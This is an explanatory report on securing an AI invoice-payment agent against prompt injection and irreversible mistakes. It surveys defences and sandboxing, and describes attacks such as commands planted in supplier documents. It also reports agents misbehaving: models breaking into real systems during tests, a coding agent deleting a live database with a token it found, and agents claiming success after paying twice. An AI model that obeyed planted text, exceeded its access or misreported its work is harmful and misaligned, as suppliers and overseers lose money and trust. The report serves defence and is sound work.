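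*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) tested two small open-weight models on 13 tasks involving email, files, databases and industrial controls, with commands planted in the material the models read. In one version, a separate program compared each proposed action with what the user's request authorised. The models proposed the attacker's action in 64% and 84% of these runs, about as often as with no defence (67% and 86%). The program let that action through in only 1.3% and 7.7% of runs.

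Access limits can reduce the invoice company's losses in the same way, without making the model more reliable. In the earlier illustration, one in every 1,000 uncaught harmful actions changes a supplier's bank details and costs about $1 million. Removing the agent's permission to edit bank details cuts the average loss per uncaught harmful action from $1,250 to about $250, and the expected daily loss from $500 to $100. The model would still attempt such a change about once every seven years.

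Clerks then have to make these edits. If suppliers change their bank details 20 times a day and each edit takes 15 minutes, the work costs $200 a day at $40 an hour, half of the $400 it saves.

A limit also has to be narrow. Aljumaily and colleagues collected 33 variants of attacks that work when nothing blocks them. A list of permitted tools would have let 27 of them through. Simple checks on the tools' arguments would have let through 18, stricter checks 6, and rules tied to the particular task 1. For the invoice company, a rule tied to the task would be "this run may pay supplier 4417 up to $180" rather than "this agent may order payments", which only permits a tool.

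### Six layers around the invoice pipeline

The company can process each invoice in a fresh container, a closed-off section of a computer, and delete the container afterwards so that text planted by one supplier can't survive in a file that a later run reads. A virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer with its own operating system, gives stronger separation but takes longer to start. Neither limits payments, because those happen at the bank.

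**File limits.** Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes three settings for a folder: read-only, read-write, and read-write without deletion. The invoice agent could have read-only access to incoming invoices and permission to add draft ledger entries but not delete them.

**Outgoing network rules.** The safest starting point is to block every outside address and then allow the few that the pipeline needs, such as the bank's. Suppliers' websites are harder to allow safely, because a request to a website can carry company data. A separate tool could fetch the pages from a machine that holds no company data, and accept only web addresses already in the supplier records.

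**Short-lived credentials.** An agent with the company's permanent bank login could use it for anything, at any time. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) proposes a "lease", which permits one operation on one object and expires once used or after a set time. For the office paper, the lease might allow one payment of up to $180 to supplier 4417 within ten minutes. A lease can only narrow what the user authorised. In a replay of 3,746 security-sensitive events from existing tests, the program that checks leases accepted no unsafe action. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tested the method against attackers who adapt, or measured how much it slows an agent down.

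**Separate logins for reading and writing.** Steps that only read or compare information can use a login that can't change anything. If the delivery note at step four contains a command to pay someone, the agent can't obey it then because its login can't make payments. But the command is still in the model's input at step nine, when the harness switches to the payment login, so the payment needs its own limits.

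**Spending caps.** A flat cap of $5,000 per payment would stop a $12,000 mistake but would still allow a $5,000 payment on a $180 invoice. It would also send every invoice above $5,000 to a clerk, which would cost about $1,330 a day if 2% of the 10,000 daily invoices exceed the cap and each takes ten minutes. Capping each payment at the amount still owed on its purchase order avoids both problems, though invoices without an order still need a clerk. The bank should also enforce a cap if it can, in case the harness has a fault. Limiting the total loss requires a count shared by all runs, because even with a cap on each payment, 10,000 runs that each lose $180 would cost $1.8 million in a day.

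### How Anthropic isolates three products

Anthropic uses a different degree of isolation for each of its three main agent products. Its chat service, claude.ai, runs code in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's files. This keeps the possible damage small but also limits what the model can do.

Claude Code, a programming agent, runs on the developer's own computer. Its sandbox lets it read files but write only inside the project folder, and blocks the network by default. After Anthropic added the sandbox, permission requests fell by 84%, because the agent no longer had to ask about actions the sandbox made safe.

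At launch, Claude Cowork, which is for general office work, ran inside a virtual machine that could access only its settings folder and the folder the user had chosen. The user's passwords and keys stayed outside. Anthropic chose the stricter boundary because most office workers can't judge whether a technical command is safe. The same is true of invoice clerks, so the invoice company shouldn't rely on them to approve exceptions to its network or file rules.

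The virtual machine caused problems of its own. When it failed to start, Cowork stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent's control loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Customers' security software also couldn't monitor activity inside the machine. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but Anthropic acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

In the failures Anthropic describes, the standard isolation software worked and the faults were in the parts Anthropic had built around it. In one case, data left Cowork through an address that the network rules correctly allowed. The rules checked where the data was going but not whose account would receive it. Anthropic now also requires each request to carry the session's own credential, and it advises assuming that the agent can use every function at a permitted address. For the invoice company, permission to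 reach the bank's address should therefore cover only payments made from the company's own account with the lease for the invoice being paid.

Researchers also reported three flaws in which Claude Code acted on a project's files before the user had confirmed that the project was trustworthy. Claude Code now reads the project's settings only after the user agrees. In an internal Anthropic exercise, an employee was tricked into giving Claude Code harmful instructions, and it stole data in 24 of 25 attempts. The model's defences had nothing unusual to detect because the instructions came from a legitimate user. Anthropic concludes that only limits on file and network access would have stopped the theft.

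### Limits that nobody had tested

A company can also believe it has an access limit when it doesn't. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

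The models in these tests were told that they were in a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner had left internet access on without either of them knowing. The models mostly assumed that the real systems they found were part of the exercise. The most serious case exposed a database with several hundred rows of live data. The earliest incident was in April, and the two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach had noticed nothing.

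OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, but here the path to the internet was open. Watching the agents would have been a slow way to find it, since only about one run in 23,500 led to an intrusion. Trying to reach an outside address from the agent's machine can reveal an open path at once. Anthropic says that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped.

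The invoice company can do the same with the agent's own logins and a set of dummy accounts. It should try to open an unlisted website, change a bank detail, reuse an expired lease and pay more than the cap, and every attempt should fail. The company needs to repeat the test whenever it changes the harness, a connector or a login.

### Six designs for reading untrusted text

Even with all six layers, some part of the pipeline has to read suppliers' documents and some part has to make payments. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to arrange this. Their guiding principle is that untrusted text an agent has read must be unable to trigger any consequential action.

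- Action selector: the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results. It could, for example, answer a supplier's question by sending a standard link.
- Plan-then-execute: the model fixes its list of actions before it reads any untrusted text.
- Map-reduce: a separate model reads each document and returns only a narrow answer, such as whether it is an invoice. A program or another model then combines the answers.
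- Dual model: one model has tools but never sees untrusted text, and another reads the text but has no tools.
- Code-then-execute: the model writes a program for the task, and the harness runs it on the untrusted data.
- Context minimisation: the harness removes text from the model's input once it has served its purpose. It might delete a supplier's question after the model has turned it into a database search.

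### Plan-then-execute

Suppose the model receives only its tool descriptions and the company's instruction to process invoice 5521. It plans to read the invoice, look up the purchase order and delivery note, fetch the supplier's bank account from the company's records, enter the invoice in the ledger and pay it. The harness then allows only these actions, in this order.

If the invoice contains a command to email the supplier list to a stranger, the command fails because the plan includes no email. But a hidden sentence in the invoice might still change the details of the planned actions, such as the order number or the amount the model fills in. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that plans to send someone's calendar to their boss. A planted command can't add another email, but it can change the text of the planned one. The invoice company should therefore have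 ordinary code fetch the bank account and compare the amount with the order.

As with the approved plans described earlier, the drawback is that clerks have to handle more of the difficult invoices. They would handle fewer if the agent could read freely before writing its plan, but that would remove the protection. An action planted in a supplier's text could then appear in the plan, and the approver would have to notice it.

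### Dual model

In the dual-model design, a privileged model plans the work and calls the tools, and a quarantined model reads the invoice. The privileged model requests the order number and instructs the harness to store it as ORDER. The quarantined model returns "88231". The harness saves it and sends the privileged model only a notice that ORDER is ready. When the privileged model requests a lookup of ORDER, the harness inserts the number. It handles the amount the same way.

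Suppose the invoice contains a command to pay a different account. The quarantined model might follow the command, but it has no payment tool, so it can only return a wrong value. The harness can reject an order number that isn't five digits. But a format check won't catch an amount of $1,800 that should have been $180, so the harness still needs to compare the amount with the purchase order.

The privileged model also can't take account of details that only the quarantined model reads, such as a supplier's note that an invoice covers half of a split delivery. The company could let the quarantined model pass on one of a few fixed labels, such as "full delivery", "part delivery", "credit note" and "other". Anything marked "other" would go to a clerk. A malicious invoice could then cause a wrong label, but it couldn't pass a command to the privileged model.

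### Tracking where data came from

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) as a concrete form of the dual-model design. CaMeL also uses code-then-execute, because the privileged model writes a program based on the user's request. It adds tags to each value as the program runs, recording the value's source and who may read it. Before every tool call, CaMeL checks these tags against the rules for that tool.

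In the invoice pipeline, the bank account number would carry the tag "supplier records" and the amount the tag "invoice 5521". The payment rule might accept account numbers only from the supplier records and invoice amounts only up to the order total. If a planted command makes the quarantined model return an attacker's account number, that number carries the invoice's tag, so CaMeL blocks the payment even if the number looks normal. Tags can also keep the supplier list inside the company by marking it as readable only by staff.

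The leases that Zheng and colleagues propose also depend on knowing the source of each value. When they treated all text as equally trusted, whatever its source, their checker accepted 94% of the actions it should have refused.

Tags can miss information that leaks indirectly. Suppose a program emails a supplier only when the company's cash balance falls below $100,000. The email doesn't contain the balance, but its arrival reveals that the balance is low. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) notes that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system.

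### Security gained and work lost

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test with planted commands, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent. None of the attacks CaMeL is designed to stop succeeded, but it used about 2.8 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent. If the invoice agent uses 10 cents' worth of tokens per invoice without CaMeL, adding it would raise the daily bill from $1,000 to about $2,800. In the earlier example, 100 hostile invoices a day cost the company $1,000 at Opus 5's injection success rate, so CaMeL would cost more than it saved.

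Results like these come from fixed sets of attacks, which can make a defence look better than it is. Narisetty and colleagues note that reported attack success was near zero for most of twelve defences that relied on the model or on detectors, but adaptive attackers later broke most of the twelve more than 90% of the time.

Progent, which was tested against an adaptive attack in June 2026, has a model write a least-privilege policy from the user's request and then checks each tool call against that policy in code. It cut average attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%. The adaptive attack disguised its command as a routine, already authorised step so that the policy-writing model would allow it. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, possibly because the disguise also made the agent less likely to follow the command. The agent was a small, older model, so the test is weak evidence of how well Progent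 would protect a current model from a skilled attacker.

Progent also reduced the average share of tasks completed from 45.2% to 27.1% and needed about 15 times as many model calls. For each type of task, the table compares Progent's results with those of the task-bound program that Aljumaily and colleagues tested.

| Defence and test | Attack success, unprotected | Attack success, protected | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, protected |
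|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Progent, team chat | 58.3% | 10.8% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Progent, office workspace | 0% | 0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Task-bound rules, smaller model | 66% | 1.3% | 50% | 71% |
| Task-bound rules, larger model | 86% | 7.7% | 99% | 99% |

On the banking tasks, which are the closest to invoice work, Progent reduced attacks without reducing the number of tasks completed. On the office tasks, it halved the number completed, although no attack had succeeded without it. When Aljumaily and colleagues measured task completion without attacks, their rules helped the smaller model complete more tasks because they blocked its unauthorised actions, which had occurred in 40% of harmless runs. The invoice company does the same job thousands of times a day, so it can write and test its rules by hand instead of asking a model to write new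 ones for each run.

Two other 2026 studies disagree about how much enforcement outside the model helps. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested defences against an attacker that adapted after each failure and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets. The attacker broke every defence that relied on the model to protect itself. The only defence that held was a filter written in ordinary code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. However, a wrong payment to a genuine supplier is harder to recognise than a leaked secret, because a filter can search for a secret specified in advance.

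*INFUSE* (October 2026) found no measurable security gain from either Progent or a CaMeL-style system in an agent that writes free-form computer commands. The researchers had to adapt both systems to this use, and they limit their conclusion to those adaptations. A likely difficulty is that one free-form command can do many different things, so it is harder to write rules for than a payment form with five fields. The invoice company's agent doesn't need a command line.

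### Keeping permissions out of the conversation

An outside check can still fail if what it allows depends on text that an attacker can influence. This may happen in long runs, when the conversation becomes too long for the model's input and the harness replaces the earlier part with a model-written summary.

Fei, Fei and colleagues studied context compaction in two coding agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (November 2026). In all 1,108 automatic summaries they recorded, the harness inserted the summary as if the user had written it. A system like Progent, which derives permissions from the user's latest message, would then treat the summary as the user's request.

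In one experiment, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. An attacker had written the notice, which listed a different account. After the harness had summarised the conversation, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, or 59% when a newer model wrote the permissions. Permissions derived from the user's own words never allowed it.

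A better summary can't fully solve this. Let p be the probability that the system allows payment to an account from a genuine notice, and f the probability that it allows payment to one from a forged notice. Fei and colleagues prove that, for any system that has only the text to go by,

p − f ≤ d

where d is the total variation distance, a measure from 0 to 1 of how well anyone could tell the two kinds of text apart. If d is 0.1, a system that accepts 95% of genuine notices must also accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the forgeries are indistinguishable, it accepts both equally often.

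The proposed solution stores the user's messages unchanged, with a code that proves where they came from, and derives permissions only from those messages. The agent still reads the summary. In 40 test runs under attack, no attacker's action succeeded, compared with seven when the permissions came from the summary. Each check took less than half a millisecond. The agent completed at most 19 tasks when it worked from the summary and 26 when it worked from the user's messages alone, compared with 27 before any summarising. The solution doesn't help when the user leaves the choice of payee to a document.

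Fixing the permissions at the first request also keeps the summary from changing them, but makes the agent much less useful. In separate tests without attacks, agents with fixed permissions completed the second task in only 7 of 60 cases, compared with 41 when the system derived new permissions for each request. CaMeL, which ties permissions to individual values, also did fairly well after summarising, with the attacker's action succeeding in 3 of 36 runs.

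The invoice company's instructions don't change from one invoice to the next, so its solution can be simpler. It can keep payees, payment limits and holds in a database that the agent can't edit, and have the harness look them up just before each payment. Even if a summary of a 100-step reconciliation includes "new bank details confirmed", the payment still goes to the account on file.

### Harm within permitted access

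Access limits can't prevent harm that uses only the access the job requires. In tests by Aljumaily and colleagues, every attack that got past the task-bound rules came from one task, in which the agent was allowed to write a report and the attacker wanted it to contain a false statement. They also simulated a model that always obeys the attacker. The rules still let some unauthorised action through in 23% of runs, but average harm fell from 10 to 0.69 on a ten-point scale. The 0.69 figure probably understates the remaining harm, because the scale rates each action by the tool used, so a false report about pressure in an industrial plant counts as minor.

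The invoice agent could pay a genuine supplier for goods that never arrived, or pay the same invoice twice while the order still has enough unspent funds. Each payment would use the right login, go to the account on file and stay within the cap. The records might not reveal a problem either. Anthropic warns that after a planted command has misled an agent, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

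Tighter limits would eventually stop the pipeline from doing its job. Narisetty and colleagues say the deepest open problem for this approach is tasks in which untrusted text has to lead to a real action. Paying invoices is such a task, because the supplier's document prompts the payment. To reduce the losses that remain, the company has to check whether each payment is correct or be able to get the money back.

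## Which mistakes can be undone or stopped early?

When a wrong payment gets past every access limit, the company can still avoid most of the loss by canceling the payment before it goes out, getting the money back, or catching the fault before it repeats. Its options depend on the kind of action and how soon someone notices the mistake.

### Three classes of action

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action exactly. Someone must have recorded the full earlier state, whoever took the action must be able to restore that state without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An action that doesn't meet all three may still be reversible, though not exactly, if a second action can repair most of its effects. Otherwise, it is irreversible.

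| Action in the invoice pipeline | Class | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ledger entry | Reversible | Delete the draft | Nothing |
| Final ledger entry | Reversible at a cost | Post an opposite entry | Two extra lines in the ledger and an accountant's time |
| Sent payment | Irreversible | Ask the recipient to return it | Possibly the whole loss |

How easily a mistake can be undone depends on the circumstances. A ledger entry is harder to undo once the company has sent its monthly accounts to a lender. A regular supplier will usually credit a duplicate payment against its next invoice, but a criminal won't return the money. Because the harness can't distinguish between these recipients in advance, it should treat every payment as irreversible.

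Irreversible actions are common among the tools agents use. Waghmare and Sufi classified 536 tools. Of the 203 that do more than read, they put 115 in the least reversible class. These labels are drafts. Sufi reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance and agreed with only 75. Most of the disagreements moved a tool to a less reversible class, so the draft labels may overstate how reversible the tools are.

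Restoring a saved copy exactly can still do damage. In the same researchers' file experiments, it erased changes that a colleague had made after the copy was saved. If the invoice company restored Monday's ledger to remove one wrong entry, it would also lose Tuesday's correct ones. A safer method compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's change. This worked when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits still needed a decision.

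### Holding actions before release

The harness can keep an irreversible action reversible for a while by not carrying it out yet. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon*, describe a system that does this. For an invoice, it would work as follows:

1. The agent writes its ledger entry to a temporary copy. Later steps in the same run read that copy, while other runs still read the real ledger.
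2. When the agent orders the payment, the harness places the order in an outbox.
3. At the end of the run, a program checks the entry, the payment and the sources of their values together.
4. If they pass, the harness updates the real ledger and releases the payment. If they fail, it discards both.

Discarding the temporary copy took a median of 4 milliseconds in tests and left nothing behind, whereas restoring the files with Git, a common version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences. Cordon also stopped the harmful action in all 45 risky workflows, compared with 14 for imitations of existing defences. The researchers built these workflows to show the kind of fault Cordon looks for, so it may do less well elsewhere. When a person had to approve the held actions, the average task took 23% longer.

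*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) compared holding with other methods. Its experiments made workflows fail or become invalid around the time the agent sent an email, so none of the 500 emails should have gone out.

| Method | Wrong emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Compensating afterwards | 400 |
| Restoring a checkpoint and trying again | 200 |
| Holding until the end | 0 |
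| Holding, with email wrongly labelled as reversible | 300 |

The last row shows how much depends on someone at the invoice company labeling every tool correctly, including tools added later through a connector.

A held payment is also only as safe as the check that releases it, and Atomix leaves that check to its users. The harness cannot hold an action whose result the agent needs. In the earlier illustration, 300 difficult invoices a day required a step such as writing to the supplier and acting on the reply, and the supplier cannot reply until the email is sent.

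### Compensating actions

Once an action has taken effect, the company can try to compensate for it. The usual method, the saga pattern, pairs each action with one that counteracts it. After a failure, the harness runs the counteractions in reverse order. For a wrong payment, it would request a refund, post an opposite ledger entry and reopen the purchase order.

Programmers should write these pairs in advance. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticises an earlier system for asking the model to find the compensating action and its inputs, since a model can invent either. An agent that reversed the wrong ledger entry would leave the company with two errors. The harness should therefore save the entry number and the amount when it makes the original entry.

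Other runs can make an action harder to undo, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out. By the time the company reverses a ledger entry, another run may have used it to calculate how much remains on the purchase order. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep their memory over long periods, found a rollback mechanism of any kind in only 27 of 435 works.

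### Restored memory and repeated payments

A checkpoint is a saved copy of an agent's state, including its record of the run so far. After a crash, the harness can load the checkpoint and continue from there. If the agent paid an invoice after the checkpoint, the payment remains in the bank's records, but the agent no longer has any record of it and may pay again. Restoring a checkpoint may not even fix the agent, since doing so would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 failed runs described earlier.

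The standard protection is a retry key, also called an idempotency key, which is a unique code sent with the request. The bank stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns that result without making a second payment. Ordinary programs can resend the same request, but a model writes the request anew each time and may produce a different key.

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank. After each restore, the agent made up a new payment reference, so the bank treated the payment as new. All ten restored runs paid twice, while none of the ten runs without a restore did. The test was small and used one modest model, Qwen3-32B, so the rate may be lower elsewhere. But the paper also surveyed 12 agent frameworks, and none guaranteed that a tool call would take effect only once. If a pipeline used a service that a dishonest supplier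 controlled, the supplier could exploit this by making the service crash the agent just after each payment.

Restoring an earlier state can also bring back a used approval. Both attempts to reuse a one-time approval succeeded when the service checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the service kept a list of used approvals.

A key that the harness computes can fail too. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) derives the key from the agent's identity, the type of action, the content of the request and a time window. If the agent describes a payment as "office paper, invoice 5521" and then as "invoice 5521 for office paper", the key changes because the content differs. A retry in the next time window also gets a new key.

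The invoice company can avoid both problems by building the key from the supplier number and invoice number in its own records, plus an instalment number for part payments. The key then stays the same regardless of how the agent words the request or what it remembers. It won't prevent a duplicate payment if a supplier bills the same goods under two invoice numbers, so the pipeline still has to search for earlier payments.

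### When the first request may still arrive

A payment can also go out twice without a crash. If the bank doesn't answer in time, the agent can't tell whether the payment went through and may send it again. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) studied such cases in 25,930 simulated runs with nine models. The rates below are for the six strongest models, which include GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

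| What happened to the request | Runs with a duplicate action |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the confirmation got lost | 0.5% |
| It was still on its way and took effect later | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

The models usually checked whether the first action had gone through before trying again. That works when only the confirmation is missing. But if the first request is still on its way, the agent finds nothing and sends another, and both take effect.

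Li proves that checking alone can't prevent duplicates unless the agent knows the longest possible delay. If the first request might be lost, the agent eventually has to send a second, and if the first then arrives, it causes a duplicate. Waiting longer before checking prevents more duplicates but takes more time. With delays of 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour before checking avoided duplicates in 84% of runs and took 50 simulated minutes on average. Retry keys attached by the harness avoided them in 94% of runs and took 1.5 minutes.

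Making keys available for every action cut the duplicate rate from 28% to 4%. Agents changed the key on a retry only twice, and they never caused a duplicate when they reused the original. These agents did much better than those in the ACRFence test, presumably because they could still see their first attempt.

Li caused the faults deliberately, so the rates apply only after a fault occurs. Suppose one payment order in 1,000 times out while on its way. At 10,000 invoices a day and a 56% duplicate rate, the invoice company would make about six double payments a day. It would have to find them in its bank records, because agents reported success in 90% of the runs where they duplicated an action. The company should also turn off automatic retries in its harness for payments without keys. In Li's tests, such retries cut the share of runs that performed every action exactly once from 72% to 50%.

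### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, ran into a credential problem during a routine task in a test environment. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, using an access token it found in an unrelated file and a single request to the cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds. The volume held both the live database and its backups.

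The newest backup that PocketOS could restore was three months old. The next morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings.

Crane wrote his account before he knew whether Railway would recover the data. Railway recovered all of it, according to the company's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard took effect only after 48 hours and could be cancelled until then, but deletions requested by a program took effect immediately. The support thread *Postgress volume lost* shows that another customer had lost a volume through the same kind of request on 13 April. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

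That delay is the safeguard that would most clearly have changed the outcome. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, so there would have been almost two days left to cancel the deletion. A recent backup stored elsewhere, which PocketOS could restore itself, would also have saved most of the data. A narrower credential might have prevented the deletion altogether. Limiting requests would not have helped, because the agent needed only one request to delete the data.

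A delayed deletion still interrupts service. A Railway support thread, *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*, explains that the data survive but the volume is frozen during the 48-hour delay. The delay must also be longer than the time it takes to notice the mistake. Holding payments for an hour is little use if the invoice company finds its errors after two days.

### Speed times time to detection

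The PocketOS agent did its damage in a single call, but a fault in the invoice pipeline would do more damage the longer it ran:

bad payments = payments per day × share affected × days until the company stops them

A fault that affects 1% of 10,000 daily invoices causes 200 bad payments if the company finds it after two days, but only five if the company finds it in a first batch of 500. At the average loss of $1,250 per bad payment from the earlier illustration, the company loses $250,000 in the first case and $6,250 in the second.

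When the company processed 1,000 invoices a day, the same fault would have caused only 20 bad payments in two days. To keep the damage from such a fault constant while output grows tenfold, the company has to find it ten times as fast.

### Staged release

Like a bad change to the instructions, a model update can put the same flaw into every run at once. In Li's tests, Claude Opus 5.5 made no duplicates after faults that a look-up could reveal, while Microsoft's weaker MAI-Code-1.1-Flash made them in 43% of cases. A company that switched to the weaker model to save money would risk duplicates in every run. Changing the harness might not help, since the one model Li ran in four harnesses had almost the same duplicate rate in each.

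The invoice company can limit the damage by releasing the new model in stages. It would first process 500 randomly chosen invoices with the new model and the rest with the old one. Clerks would compare all 500 payments with the purchase orders and bank details, which would take about eight hours at one minute each. If the results were no worse than the old model's, the company could move to 2,000 invoices and then to all 10,000. If it also held the first 500 payments until the clerks had finished, the five bad ones would not be sent.

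If a fault affects 1% of invoices, a batch of 500 is almost certain to contain at least one error. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 39%, yet at full volume the fault would cause ten bad payments a day. A mid-month batch could also miss a fault that affects only month-end invoices. The company should release new instructions, connectors and harness code in the same way, and keep the old version ready. Going back to an old model is easy, but it doesn't recover payments already sent.

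### Rate limits and automatic stops

A rate limit caps how many actions the pipeline can take in a given time. If the company normally makes 1,000 payments an hour, a cap of 1,200 would limit the damage from an agent stuck in a loop, but not from a fault that affects 1% of payments at normal speed. Limits on rare actions can be much lower. If agents usually reverse ten ledger entries a day, the harness could stop them at 20. Cordon similarly cancels any run that tries to delete more than a set number of files.

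An automatic stop halts payments when a warning sign becomes too frequent. Suppose the bank normally rejects about one payment order in each batch of 500 (0.2%), and a fault raises that to about six. The company has to choose how many rejections in a batch should stop the pipeline.

| Stop after (illustration) | Fault caught in first batch | False stops at 20 batches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rejections | 85% | One every two or three days |
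| 5 rejections | 72% | One every two weeks |

Under the stricter rule, the company would catch more faults early, but it would have to restart a working pipeline several times a fortnight, and invoices would pile up each time.

The bank won't reject a payment to the wrong supplier if the account is valid. The company might learn of the mistake only when the unpaid supplier complains, perhaps 30 days later. If the pipeline makes 10,000 payments a day and sends 1% of them to the wrong supplier, it would have made 3,000 bad payments by then. Comparing bank records with purchase orders every day would reduce that to about 100.

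The stop should run outside the agent. It should block new payments and cancel held ones, but the agent can keep reading invoices so that less work piles up.

### What these safeguards cost

Holding every payment for a day could cost more than it saves. Suppose 100 invoices a day each offer a $10 discount for prompt payment, and the delay would forfeit it. The company would lose $1,000 a day, twice its limit for expected losses. It could instead hold only large payments and those to recently changed accounts, where a mistake is likely to cost most.

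Storage is a smaller expense. If each run saves 5 megabytes and the company keeps the copies for 30 days, it needs about 1.5 terabytes. But those copies contain suppliers' bank details, so the company has more sensitive data to protect. Programmers also have to write and maintain a class, a key and a compensating action for each tool that changes something.

Some systems offer neither an undo nor retry keys. If the company's bank is one of them, the harness can look for the first payment before it retries, but as Li's results show, that payment may not be visible yet. It is safer to have a clerk ask the bank about any payment whose outcome is unknown. If the bank can't recall a payment, the company has to find any mistakes before sending it.

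## Who checks the actions when there are too many for people?

The usual way to catch a wrong payment before it goes out is an approval gate, a point where the pipeline waits for a person to allow an action. After its growth, the invoice company runs 200,000 steps a day. If 5% of them need two minutes of review each, that is 10,000 reviews and about 333 hours of work a day, enough for 42 full-time reviewers. If only 0.5% need review, the company needs about four reviewers.

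The 5% figure is realistic because each of the 10,000 daily invoices ends in a payment order. (The earlier estimate of 21 clerks allowed only one minute per payment.) At $40 an hour, reviewing every payment would cost about $13,300 a day, more than the $10,000 a day the company would expect to lose with no controls.

The work would also be monotonous. In the illustration, each reviewer would read about 240 requests a day. The agents attempt two harmful actions a day, and even if both always appeared among the 10,000 requests, each reviewer would see a harmful one about once a month.

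### How people use approval gates

The best data on approvals come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which for a long time asked its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) shows that new users let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

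Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The Decoder read the same figures as showing that experienced users don't intervene much more often. Anthropic argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. The interruption rate doesn't show how often users stopped something harmful. In 32% of interruptions they supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

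Watching also suits programming better than payments. A programmer can usually test a change and reverse it, but a clerk who notices a wrong payment going out is already too late. In the same study, Anthropic used Claude to classify nearly a million tool calls by its customers' agents and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. By comparison, payments make up 5% of the invoice pipeline's steps.

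By August, users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands were probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. However, 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a shell command, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving. A clerk's long record of approving one kind of payment, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the company can stop checking those payments.

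Some approval prompts give people too little information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. A clerk asked to approve "$180 to supplier 4417" has the same problem unless the prompt also shows the purchase order and any recent change to the supplier's bank account.

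### A test of human attention

Anthropic also tested how well people notice dangerous commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and they knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%). Auto mode, the automated check that Anthropic sells as part of Claude Code, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

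The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, though testers who clicked through prompts quickly may also have been more likely to reach the fiftieth. Fatigue can't be the main reason for the low overall rate, because even fresh testers missed about five in six dangerous commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result favoured it. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own projects might do better. An accountant whose whole job is to check payments might do better still. The test is good evidence that people miss rare dangers when prompts interrupt other work, but it doesn't measure how often a trained reviewer would miss them.

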